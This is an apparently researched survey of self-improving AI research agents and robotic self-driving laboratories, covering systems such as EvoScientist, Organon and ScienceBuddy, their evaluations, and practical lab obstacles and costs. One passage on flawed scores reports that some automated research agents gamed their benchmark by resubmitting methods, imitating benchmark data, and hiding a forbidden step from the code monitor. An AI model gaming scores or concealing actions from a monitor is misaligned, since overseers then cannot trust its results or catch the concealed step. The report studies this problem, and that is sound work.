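LabApprentice works on a bench that people have set up. *Self-Building Labs*, a November 2026 paper from researchers in Toronto and Amsterdam, describes a system that also helps set up the laboratory. Given a scientific goal, an agent running GPT-6 Astra identifies missing robot skills and procedures and tries to develop them.

#### Building the digital twin

The agent starts with photographs, the equipment's model numbers and any existing software interfaces. It finds or builds a 3D model of each device, including moving parts such as doors, and arranges the models in a simulator. A camera on the robot's wrist then photographs the real bench from several positions, and the agent shifts the simulated devices until the simulated views match these photographs.

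The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can check a planned movement for collisions in the digital twin before sending it to the real robot.

#### Developing a skill

Simulation is usually accurate enough for the agent to learn to carry a plate across the room, but the agent has to practise on the real robot, with cameras and force sensors, to learn to place the plate in a holder. One holder, in the drawer of an instrument that separates chemical mixtures, leaves as little as 0.19 mm on each side of the plate.

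The agent first tried to pull this drawer open with magnets that people had attached. The magnets came apart before the drawer was fully open, so the agent switched to hooking a gripper finger behind the front panel.

Once a method works repeatedly, the agent saves it as a Python script with sensor checks and recovery steps. The script runs without the language model because reasoning through every movement was too slow for chemical work. The model takes over again only if something unexpected happens.

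#### The quantum-dot test

To test the whole system, the researchers had it make quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow when light hits them. The agent planned a plate with 48 combinations of acidity and ingredient ratios, each in two wells. It sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot. A robot arm then took the plate to a sealing machine and on to an instrument that heated it to 60 °C and measured its glow over eight hours.

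Several wells glowed strongly, with the brightest in the most alkaline group. People had prepared the solutions, described the layout and approved the plan. The test used one plate, and the agent didn't use the results to design another. The test is therefore evidence that the agent can connect separate machines into a working procedure, but it doesn't test whether the system can run a closed loop.

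#### What happened in the real world

| What the agent did | Setting |
|---|---|
| Prepared, sealed and measured the quantum-dot plate | Real laboratory |
| Loaded a plate into the instrument with the drawer | Real laboratory |
| Designed, printed and installed a holder for vials | Real laboratory |
| Ran ten light-driven reactions on an existing automated platform | Real laboratory, with expert supervision |
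| Screened 10,000 combinations of equipment position and grip angle in a sealed glovebox | Simulation |
| Coordinated several robots at different workstations | Simulation |
| Sent a sample by lift to another part of a building | Simulation of a building still under construction |

On the existing platform, the agent built a model of how liquid moves through the tubing. In 12 tests that it hadn't used to fit the model, the liquid took 5 to 10 minutes to arrive and did so within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. A laboratory could reuse such a model to plan later experiments. A supervising operator had to help establish how deep a needle should go, because the cameras couldn't show it.

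The researchers also had to step in when agents kept disagreeing without reaching a decision. Some devices failed without returning an error message, so the agent couldn't detect the failure.

*Self-Building Labs* leaves the measurement of self-improvement to future work, which would examine whether repeated cycles improve performance and reduce the engineering and human help that new tasks need. Controls like LabApprentice's would be one way to test this.

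### Training a model on laboratory results

All these systems keep their experience outside the language model. A laboratory could instead use its results to change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model would propose experiments, the laboratory would measure the outcomes, and training would make proposals like the successful ones more likely. The model might then apply what it had learned to problems unlike any described in stored notes, but the lessons would be harder to check. As Xu and colleagues point out, people can read and correct experience that an agent stores as code and notes, whereas nobody can easily read a stopping rule in a model's weights.

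Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI*, proposed updating models after each cycle of experiments, using methods that change only a small share of the weights. The paper contains no test of this proposal.

#### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Periodic Labs has the most explicit plans of any company. Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led the work behind GNoME, founded it in 2025. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, its main goal is to discover a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance at temperatures well above those most superconductors need.

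In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic Labs promises that its laboratories will produce data available nowhere else, including data from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* reports that the company intends to train stronger models on these data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes the same plan and adds that the results of physical experiments would provide the signal for reinforcement learning.

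a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a venture capital firm that led an investment in the company, goes a little further. It states that Periodic is already using reinforcement learning and additional training on specialist material to build systems for industrial customers. The firm has a financial interest in the company, and its description includes no measurements of how well the systems work.

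No known published result shows that a language model did better research after Periodic trained it on the company's own experiments. The same is true of Lila Sciences, another company that combines AI models with automated laboratories. Either company may have results that it hasn't published or that have attracted little notice.

#### The closest published evidence

AssayFormer, the statistical program for gene screens, is probably the closest to a published success, because it could apply what it learned from earlier screens to new ones. But it isn't a language model, and it learned from existing records rather than from a laboratory running its own experiments.

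Some robots also learn movements through training. Chen and colleagues report that their water-treatment robot's trained control policies worked when people moved the instruments. This training makes a robot better at handling equipment, which is different from making a model better at deciding what to test.

#### Wrong results as training data

Periodic's first laboratory makes inorganic materials from powders, as A-Lab does, so it will face a similar problem in identifying its products. If software mistook a known compound for a new one, reinforcement learning would reward the recipe that produced it. Researchers can delete an error from a skill store, but they may have to repeat the training to remove an error's effect from a trained model.

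The range of the data also matters. GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo produced a lot of data that could be used for training, but all of it concerned recipes for making one protein. A model trained on it might get better at designing those recipes without getting better at biology in general.

A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on a laboratory's past results and the other given those results as searchable notes. Both would work on a new problem with the same equipment and number of experiments. If the trained copy did no better, the laboratory could use the notes and avoid the cost of training.

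## Research agents that revise their own methods in software

LabApprentice's builders tested each condition only once, because every run occupied a robot, a bench and an operator. Researchers can test self-improvement much more thoroughly when an agent does all its research on a computer, because an attempt may take only minutes and uses no materials. They can also save a copy of the agent from before it learned anything and run the old and new versions on the same task, whereas a bench never returns to quite the same state. A program can also score the results, so an agent can try a hundred changes without a person checking each one.

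A rising score can support several different claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent got a better result on one task | Score the result again on cases the agent hasn't seen |
| The agent's new methods transfer | Run the old and new versions of the agent on tasks that are new to both |
| The agent got better at improving | Give the old and new improvement procedures the same starting agent and the same budget, and compare the gains |

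### EvoScientist

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that do machine-learning research and keep notes on what worked. The system has one memory for ideas and another for experimental techniques.

Suppose a user asks for a better way to find wrongly labelled images in a dataset. A researcher agent retrieves the two most similar notes from the memory of ideas, reads related papers and drafts up to 21 ideas, revising them in response to criticism. A rating system like the one used in chess then ranks the ideas for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity by comparing them in pairs. The agent expands the highest-ranked idea into a full proposal.

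An engineer agent retrieves one note from the memory of techniques and writes the code. It works through four stages: a first implementation, tuning, the proposed method, and tests that remove parts of the method. It has 12 to 20 attempts at each stage and reads the error logs when code fails.

A third agent then updates both memories. It summarises the top three ideas as promising directions, and records the chosen direction as a failure if the engineer never got any code to run or the new method did worse than existing ones. It also saves useful ways of preparing data and training models. The next request starts with these notes, but the rules for writing and retrieving them stay the same.

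#### What the notes improved

Lyu and colleagues tested EvoScientist on 30 research questions about AI and compared its ideas with those of seven other systems. A language model judged all the comparisons, and three people with PhD-level expertise also judged the comparisons with four of the seven. The human judges found EvoScientist's idea more novel than AI Scientist-v2's in 73% of cases and less novel in 17%. They found it more feasible in 50% and less feasible in 33%.

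These results compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the notes helped. An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, gives better evidence of that. Without notes on ideas, the system lost to the full version on novelty in 80% of comparisons and on feasibility in 83%. However, only the language model judged these comparisons, and the researchers did not measure whether the preferred ideas led to better experimental results.

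Notes on techniques raised the share of code that ran successfully from 34% to 45%, averaged over the four stages. But for the proposed method, the new part of the research, it rose only from 20.3% to 21.6%. If the overall average weights each stage equally, the other three stages averaged about 39% without the notes and 52% with them. The notes therefore helped mostly with more routine programming. The engineer agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may make fewer of the mistakes that such notes prevent.

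The team also submitted six papers by EvoScientist to a conference track for AI-written research, which accepted all six but only 32% of submissions overall. This is a good result for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the memories helped, because the team submitted no papers written without them.

*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competing system, gives EvoScientist only partial credit for changing itself, saying that it accumulates text without revising its own skills or workflow. But the released EvoScientist software includes a component that writes reusable skills, so the criticism applies more to the system that Lyu and colleagues tested than to the current program.

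### Organon

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its search procedure while it works on a task. The system builds on evolutionary search, in which software keeps a population of programs, picks one as a parent, has a language model modify it, scores the result and decides which programs survive. People usually fix the rules for these steps in advance, but Organon's agent can change all of them, along with its tools, memory, instructions to worker agents and the order in which it does things. It can't change the official scoring program or the limit of 100 new programs per task.

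The agent runs a batch of attempts, inspects the records, decides whether to revise its method, and continues with the same population. In a programming-contest puzzle about stacked boxes, the records showed that large redesigns had succeeded only when the parent program was smaller than about 27 kilobytes. The agent changed its selection rule to consider program size. It then discovered that its survival rule, which kept the highest-scoring programs, had already removed the small ones, so it changed that rule to protect the best small program.

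The agent can also undo its changes. In the same task, it went back from eight parallel workers to five after measuring how fast they produced programs.

#### Results on 21 tasks

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. All four could try up to 100 programs per task and used the same language model, except for 38 attempts that Organon sent to a different one.

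| Type of task | Tasks | Organon's result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 10 | Best on all ten, with an average score 20.5% above EvoX's |
| Faster programs for graphics processors | 4 | Best on three |
| Mathematical constructions | 3 | Best on one |
| Managing computer systems | 4 | Best on three, by 1.1% or less, and tied on one |

The contest results are strong evidence of better programs, because the final scores came from private test cases that the search had not used, but they are weaker evidence that revising the method caused the improvement. Ahmed and colleagues report that in 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total gain came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, so even a system that never revised its method would probably make most of its progress after the fourth attempt.

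The evaluation lacked a control in which Organon ran with revisions switched off. It also limited the number of programs rather than the amount of computing, so the agent could use extra computing to diagnose problems. In six tasks, the agent added checks that could catch and repair faulty programs before the official scoring. Such checks are a legitimate improvement, but a comparison using equal amounts of computing would show whether they justified the extra computing.

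Organon starts each new task with its original method. Ahmed and colleagues leave carrying methods from one task to the next for future work, along with repeated runs and ablations.

### ScienceBuddy

Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2026) change both the harness and the model's weights in *ScienceBuddy*, a workspace for biomedical researchers with tools for searching databases and analysing data. They test self-improvement on questions about scientific literature, biological databases, laboratory protocols, and genes and their variants.

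Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to train cheaply, answers the questions. Each cycle begins with changes to its harness. A much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, reads records of the small model's work and proposes one edit, such as a new instruction for looking up where a gene lies on a chromosome. The system tests the old and new harnesses on the same questions and keeps the edit only if the score rises. After ten of these steps, it freezes the harness and trains the small model by reinforcement learning.

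#### How the reinforcement learning works

ScienceBuddy uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the method compares each score with the others for the same task:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / s

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The full formula adds a small number to s to avoid division by zero.) Suppose one of four attempts gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempt more likely and that of the others less likely.

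If all four attempts fail, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the task. A better harness can therefore help training by making some previously impossible tasks occasionally solvable. After 20 training updates, the next cycle begins with the trained model and the latest harness.

#### Three cycles

Accuracy on test questions rose from 42.2% to 73.3% over three cycles. By the end, the system correctly answered a third of all the questions after initially getting them wrong, and it got only 2.2% wrong that it had initially answered correctly. The percentages fit a test of as few as 45 questions, but even then the change is far too large to be luck.

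The scores used for choosing the harness show less regular progress:

| Cycle | Before the harness edits | After the harness edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 34.4% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 70.0% |

The score fell by ten points between the first and second cycles, when training changed the model. Noise may have exaggerated the fall, because 44.4% was the best of several noisy scores. After the next round of training, the score rose by 14 points. Training and harness edits can therefore interfere with each other as well as help.

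Xue and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. Editing only the harness raised first-response accuracy from 31.1% to 51.1%. Training only the model raised the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts from 48.3% to 67.8%. The two tests measured success differently, and they don't show whether alternating the changes works better than using the same amount of computing on only one of them.

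The methods transferred to new test questions, but only to questions of the same types. GPT-6 Astra also wrote the edits, so some of the improvement may have come from a strong model teaching a weak one. A laboratory that already uses the strongest available model could not count on the same benefit.

### Testing four systems on new scientific tasks

In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-improving agents do better on unfamiliar scientific data. They included EvoScientist but not Organon or ScienceBuddy. The agents could change up to four components: their solutions, memory, harness and improver (the procedure that produces further changes). All used the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with fixed weights.

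The researchers built 38 pairs of practice tasks from datasets in physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space science. Each pair had a data-analysis task and a modelling task, in which the agent had to predict measurements. Another 20 modelling tasks, from different datasets, served as the test.

Each of the four systems practised separately on six sets of tasks: all the analysis tasks, all the modelling tasks, and the modelling tasks from each of the four fields. The researchers froze the resulting 24 changed agents, then ran them and the four original agents up to three times on every test task. This allowed up to 1,680 runs, which would be impractical at a laboratory bench.

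For most purposes, the score is

q = e<sub>ref</sub> / (e<sub>ref</sub> + e)

where e is how far the agent's result is from a perfect one and e<sub>ref</sub> is the same distance for a reference solution. Matching the reference gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1. If the reference is 10 units from perfect and the agent is 8, the agent scores 10/18, or 0.56.

| System | What it could change | Practice sets that led to a gain | Range of changes in score |
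|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | Solutions, memory, harness | 6 of 6 | +0.4% to +2.2% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | Solutions, memory | 4 of 6 | −0.4% to +2.6% |
| HyperAgents | Solutions, memory, harness, improver | 2 of 6 | −2.5% to +1.7% |
| SIA-H | Solutions, harness | 0 of 6 | −3.3% to −0.5% |

Half of the 24 changed agents did worse than the originals, and the average change across all 24 was −0.02%. Even the agents that improved overall did worse on at least eight of the 20 tasks. The highest average score came from SIA-H before it had practised.

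EvoScientist's steady gains are encouraging, particularly because it never saw official scores on the practice tasks, but the gains were small. After it practised on the analysis tasks, for example, its average score rose from 0.505 to 0.509, which is within the normal variation between runs.

#### Lessons that helped or misfired

During practice, HyperAgents found that its internal checks had overstated how well complicated models performed. It therefore stored a rule to choose the simplest model whenever several had nearly equal scores. One test task was to estimate the flow of carbon dioxide between land and air from the weather at the time. With only three years of data to check against, many models scored nearly the same. In two of the three runs, the agent followed the rule and submitted the historical average for each month and time of day, ignoring the weather. In the third, it averaged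 these values with estimates from a model that used the weather. All three runs did worse than every run of the original agent.

EvoScientist learned from the analysis tasks to write a separate program that checked its calculations. It did this in 38 of 60 test runs, up from two of 60 before practice. In a task about growing cracks, the check revealed a bug that had made the predictions constant for each specimen, and the corrected run beat all the original runs. In a task about infrared spectra, the check confirmed that the calculations were correct, but the agent had chosen a poor model.

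Lessons from one field sometimes helped more in another. Practice on chemistry raised EvoScientist's physics score by 7.3% and its chemistry score by only 0.2%. The agent had learned to test its models under the same conditions as the final scoring, which helped on two physics tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data.

A laboratory agent should therefore save each lesson with the circumstances in which it worked. The evidence for this is limited, because Xu, Qin and colleagues used one language model and only 20 test tasks, and gave some systems little practice. HyperAgents, for instance, produced just four new versions of itself in each setting. A stronger model might also be better at recognising when a rule doesn't apply.

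### Has any agent become better at improving?

None of these tests shows that an agent became better at improving itself. HyperAgents could rewrite its improver, but *RecurSciBench* evaluated only the part of the system that carries out tasks. Xu, Qin and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten improver would produce bigger gains than the original.

Organon's design comes close because its agent also corrects the tools it uses to judge its own changes. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, it corrected a faulty check and discovered that one of its programs had become worse. The correction probably led to better decisions later, but nobody compared the corrected procedure with the old one from the same starting point.

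ScienceBuddy's improver includes a fixed copy of GPT-6 Astra. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that better answers therefore don't imply a stronger improvement mechanism.

HyperAgents does not directly compare its original and final improvers, though this test would be practical to run in software. Researchers would need to repeat it several times because the differences found so far are small.

### Evidence from AI companies' own research

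Agents already do a growing share of the research that produces new AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

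The doubling since March is evidence of rapid progress, but the agents' revisions to their own methods may not have caused it. OpenAI released new models during that time, and its researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

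OpenAI as a whole may still be getting better at improving its models, if each generation of agents speeds up work on the next. That would be recursive improvement with people in the loop. Forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on how strong this effect is, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

#### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a more controlled test. Agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules.

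For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing the method's results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

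For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean discouraged agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

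The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the behaviour in simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the training methods transfer. But the small models improved, while the agents' own weights and harness stayed the same.

#### The comparison with human researchers

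Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people got only one attempt per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The results are better evidence that many cheap attempts can beat a few expert ones when a program can score them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, excluding the computers that trained the small models. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

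The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results.

In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten problems. These scores don't cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour, but the test shows that one Claude model can already do part of the work of training another.

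### How a flawed score rewards the wrong change

Automatic scoring lets an agent try many changes, but the more it tries, the more often errors in the score can mislead it. In their survey of self-improvement, Liu and colleagues warn that a score that doesn't match the real goal can steer changes in the wrong direction.

Random error alone can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. An agent that saves the winning method will wrongly record it as better than the others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents' best scores are too high for this reason.

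Some of their agents exploited the randomness by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that checked their code. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The actual rate could be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots.

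The score can also be measured under conditions that differ from those in which people will use the result. During its search, Organon measured one graphics program as 3.20 times as fast as the standard version. A separate measurement on a cloud service put it at 2.29 times, below EvoX's 2.75.

A bug in the agent's own rules can have a similar effect. In one Organon task, a survival rule worked backwards, so the search kept the five weakest programs and discarded the best ones, even though the official scorer was working correctly. The agent found the mistake by examining which programs had survived, then restored a discarded program that became the ancestor of the final winner.

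Testing on several benchmarks helps, because when Anthropic's agents optimised only one, the resulting method did not generalise. Researchers should also score the winning method again on hidden cases, and have the agent keep old versions so that it can undo a bad change. In a physical laboratory, the score may depend on software that interprets an instrument's readings, as it did in A-Lab, so someone also has to check the interpretation.

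### Judging research without a score

Many research decisions, such as which idea to test, can't be scored automatically. Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety experiments. It uses 92 pairs of proposals in which experienced researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

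Flipping a coin for every pair would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the model's result is only weak evidence of any ability. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody ran the experiments to see which proposals were better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness. Six models read research papers available in 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in 2026. The models covered similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

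Poor judgment matters for systems such as EvoScientist, which uses a language model to rank its ideas and saves the top three to memory as promising directions before any experiment has tested them. If the ranking is wrong, later projects will be biased towards similar ideas. Anthropic's automated researchers could do well without good judgment because they tested about 150 methods and used benchmarks to choose among them. A chemistry laboratory that can test only four of several thousand proposals, as in GPT-5.4's campaign with Molecule.one, still has good reason to let experts choose which four to test.

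## Obstacles reported by working laboratories

Anthropic's automated researchers could try about 150 training methods for each problem because nobody had to refill a bottle or free a jammed tray between attempts. Laboratory robots still need people for such jobs. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), autonomous systems that study gels, polymers and similar materials fail more often because they pick a mixture that clogs the dispenser or sets too early, or a setting outside the instrument's range, than because their optimiser is slightly inferior, which is rarely the cause.

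### What researchers want to automate

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of 102 materials researchers about automation. Of the 55 who described the slowest step in their laboratory work, 64% wanted to automate it. Some of the others said robots struggle with work that people find easy, such as preparing materials. Only 26% of those asked were comfortable automating their whole workflow. Most wanted people to keep tasks such as forming hypotheses and interpreting data.

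Hung and colleagues recruited survey respondents by email and social media, which they warn may have biased the results. The survey also predates nearly all the agents described here, so opinions about trusting software may have changed, though the difficulty of preparing materials has probably changed less.

In January 2026, the laboratory software company Cenevo ran a newer survey of 113 people who work in the life sciences. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* reports that more than 60% of the respondents' laboratories were exploring or piloting AI, mostly as an experiment, and that poor connections between systems and poor data were holding them back. Cenevo has a commercial interest in that finding.

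### Breakdowns at night

A-Lab runs overnight without staff, but it stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the robots can't always reset themselves, so the system sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

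Long unattended runs require extremely reliable equipment. The University of Liverpool's mobile robot carried out about 6,500 separate operations during its eight-day campaign in 2020. If one operation in 1,000 had failed, the robot would have stopped six or seven times. To have an even chance of finishing without a failure, it needed a failure rate of about one in 9,400, assuming that failures are independent:

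(1 − 1/9,400)<sup>6,500</sup> ≈ 0.5

Andrew Cooper, who leads the Liverpool group, told Chemistry World that it took a year to get from several failures a day to running for days at a time.

Software can recover from some faults by restarting a campaign, but a restart can't fix a problem such as a dropped vial. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system that does this after a temporary fault, such as a sensor that stops responding, but not after one that would recur, such as an impossible recipe. It calls for a person if the same fault happens twice in a row.

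A person could fix physical faults by controlling a robot arm remotely. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* with six people who had little experience of operating robots this way. In 86 trials, the participants used a 3D mouse and a camera on the arm's wrist to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder or pick up a fallen vial. In some trials a single knob controlled every movement, and in others separate keys controlled two of the arm's three rotations.

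The separate keys raised the success rate for the interrupted transfer from 71% to 86%, but with 14 trials per method, that is a difference of only two. The evidence on speed is better, since operators finished about 26 seconds sooner on average with the keys. In another test, operators lined up the camera with a marker in fewer than half of their first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on their sixth, so a laboratory could probably train its night staff quickly. However, the researchers staged all the faults, and an operator can't use the arm to repair the arm.

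Some faults don't trigger an alert. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that mobile robots usually operate as if everything is going to plan and get little feedback if they drop a vial. It describes a robot with cameras and odour sensors. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that a liquid handler can fail without recording an error, and that the bad data then influence the choice of later experiments. It proposes checking each protocol against the purpose of the test, then monitoring the robot during the run.

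### Loading materials and cleaning up

*AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that people cleaned equipment, restocked supplies and dealt with hardware faults at A-Lab. Ginkgo's campaign with GPT-5 depended on similar work.

A newer Liverpool robot used up its clean funnels in less than a day. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) had it make paracetamol in a one-litre reactor. A chemist set out clean funnels and vials and filled cartridges with powder before the run, and collected the product afterwards. The robot completed three syntheses in just under 21 hours without a failure, and each synthesis used one of the three funnels on the shelves.

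The robot also cleaned the reactor between runs by repeatedly washing it with hot water and taking samples to an instrument that measured how much paracetamol remained. This worked for paracetamol, which dissolves in hot water, but a stickier product might need a different solvent or scrubbing.

Brass and colleagues estimate that one robot serving five reactors could complete 120 reactions a week, compared with ten for a chemist with one reactor. But someone would still have to fill 120 cartridges and supply 120 clean funnels, and the estimate doesn't include that work. The team also says the current system can't run five reactors around the clock because it can't tell when it has misplaced an object. The three successful runs came only after extensive fine-tuning.

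### Connecting the instruments

A-Lab's engineers wrote custom software to connect its 28 devices of 16 types, according to *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Early on, the team also had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired system can take a year. A mobile robot avoids some of this work by using instruments as a person would, but the Liverpool group's first workflow still took about two years to set up, ChemistryViews reports. The researchers expected later projects to go faster.

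The paracetamol project shows that this approach works but can require a lot of adaptation. The reactor's software had no suitable programming interface, so the team wrote a program that operated its on-screen controls. An update that moves a button could break such a program. The team also motorised a valve, redesigned a vial holder to make room for the robot's gripper, and built its own powder dispenser because no commercial one met its needs. The robot's yield was 57%, close to the 60% a chemist achieved by hand.

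#### Standards

Common standards could reduce custom work. Engineers have to write 140 connections to link five agent systems to 28 devices individually, but only 33 if every agent and device uses the same protocol. Zhu and colleagues propose such a protocol, which would let an agent reserve an instrument and would attach units, calibration and uncertainty to every result. They have published a design but haven't implemented it.

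Some standards already work well. Microplates from different manufacturers fit the same machines because they all measure 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres. At the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility in New York State, 26 of 28 experimental stations use the same control software, Bluesky. Agreeing on standards is harder when laboratories have different owners. Zhu and colleagues describe a campaign that tested more than 1,000 candidate laser materials at laboratories in five places, from Toronto to Fukuoka. The campaign used the SiLA 2 standard for device control, but the team still had to write custom software to link the sites.

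Practitioners still ask for better standards. More than 50 people attended *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), an online workshop on autonomous laboratories. Their priorities included standards for connecting equipment, benchmarks that demonstrate the value of these laboratories, and tools for scientists who can't program.

#### Modular equipment

Ginkgo's carts are one answer, because staff can rearrange them to suit a new experiment. At a demonstration in February 2026, conference visitors suggested experiments in plain language, and the laboratory was running dozens of experiments that afternoon. Scientific American reports that the system can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment. This is good evidence that the carts can handle varied work, but a company demonstration doesn't show how often they break down or how long it takes to add an unfamiliar instrument.

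A laboratory that repeats one kind of experiment needs less flexibility. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week by sending plates of cells through a fixed sequence of treatment and imaging. Hung and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which tightly integrated workstations are more robust but harder to change than loosely connected modules.

### Missing records

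A-Lab's researchers know what went into the furnace, the temperature and time they set, and what came out, but not which reactions happened in between. They are installing a furnace that will track the reactions as they occur. If it works, they could tell whether a recipe failed because the ingredients never reacted or because the product formed and then broke down.

Different kinds of failure also need different labels. *AI for Science in Space* distinguishes between a valid experiment that didn't make the desired material, an unreliable measurement, and a mechanical failure. Suppose a robot spills the powder for a good recipe and the software records a yield of zero. The optimiser may then avoid similar recipes, even though the recipe was never properly tested. If the software instead attributes every disappointing result to the equipment, it will discard useful evidence.

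*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* recommends that shared datasets include failures, costs and the circumstances of each experiment. Large instruments make this difficult because they can produce more data than a facility can store. Software increasingly filters the data as they arrive, and the discarded data cannot be recovered. The roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for laboratories to record what the software removed and why.

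### What the equipment and materials cost

Prices vary enormously:

| System | Reported price | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo's installation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million | Automated experiments for a US national laboratory |
| The Innovative Genomics Institute's system in California | $1 million | Isolates microbes from the guts of cattle |
| RoboChem-Flex, from the University of Amsterdam | About $5,000 | Optimises chemical reactions |

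RoboChem-Flex's low price can be misleading, because Robohub reports that adding instruments to analyse its products automatically could cost far more than the system itself. Its developers therefore designed a 3D-printed unit that collects samples for analysis on instruments a laboratory already has. This saves money, but someone may have to carry the samples over, which interrupts the closed loop. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (2026) offers free tutorials and building instructions for other low-cost machines.

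Sharing equipment also reduces costs. In the Liverpool project, the instrument that analysed the paracetamol cost more than the robot or the reactor, so it makes sense for one robot to bring samples to the instrument from several reactors. Cloud laboratories let customers share whole facilities. Ginkgo's was getting a handful of new inquiries a day by mid-2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers got useful results.

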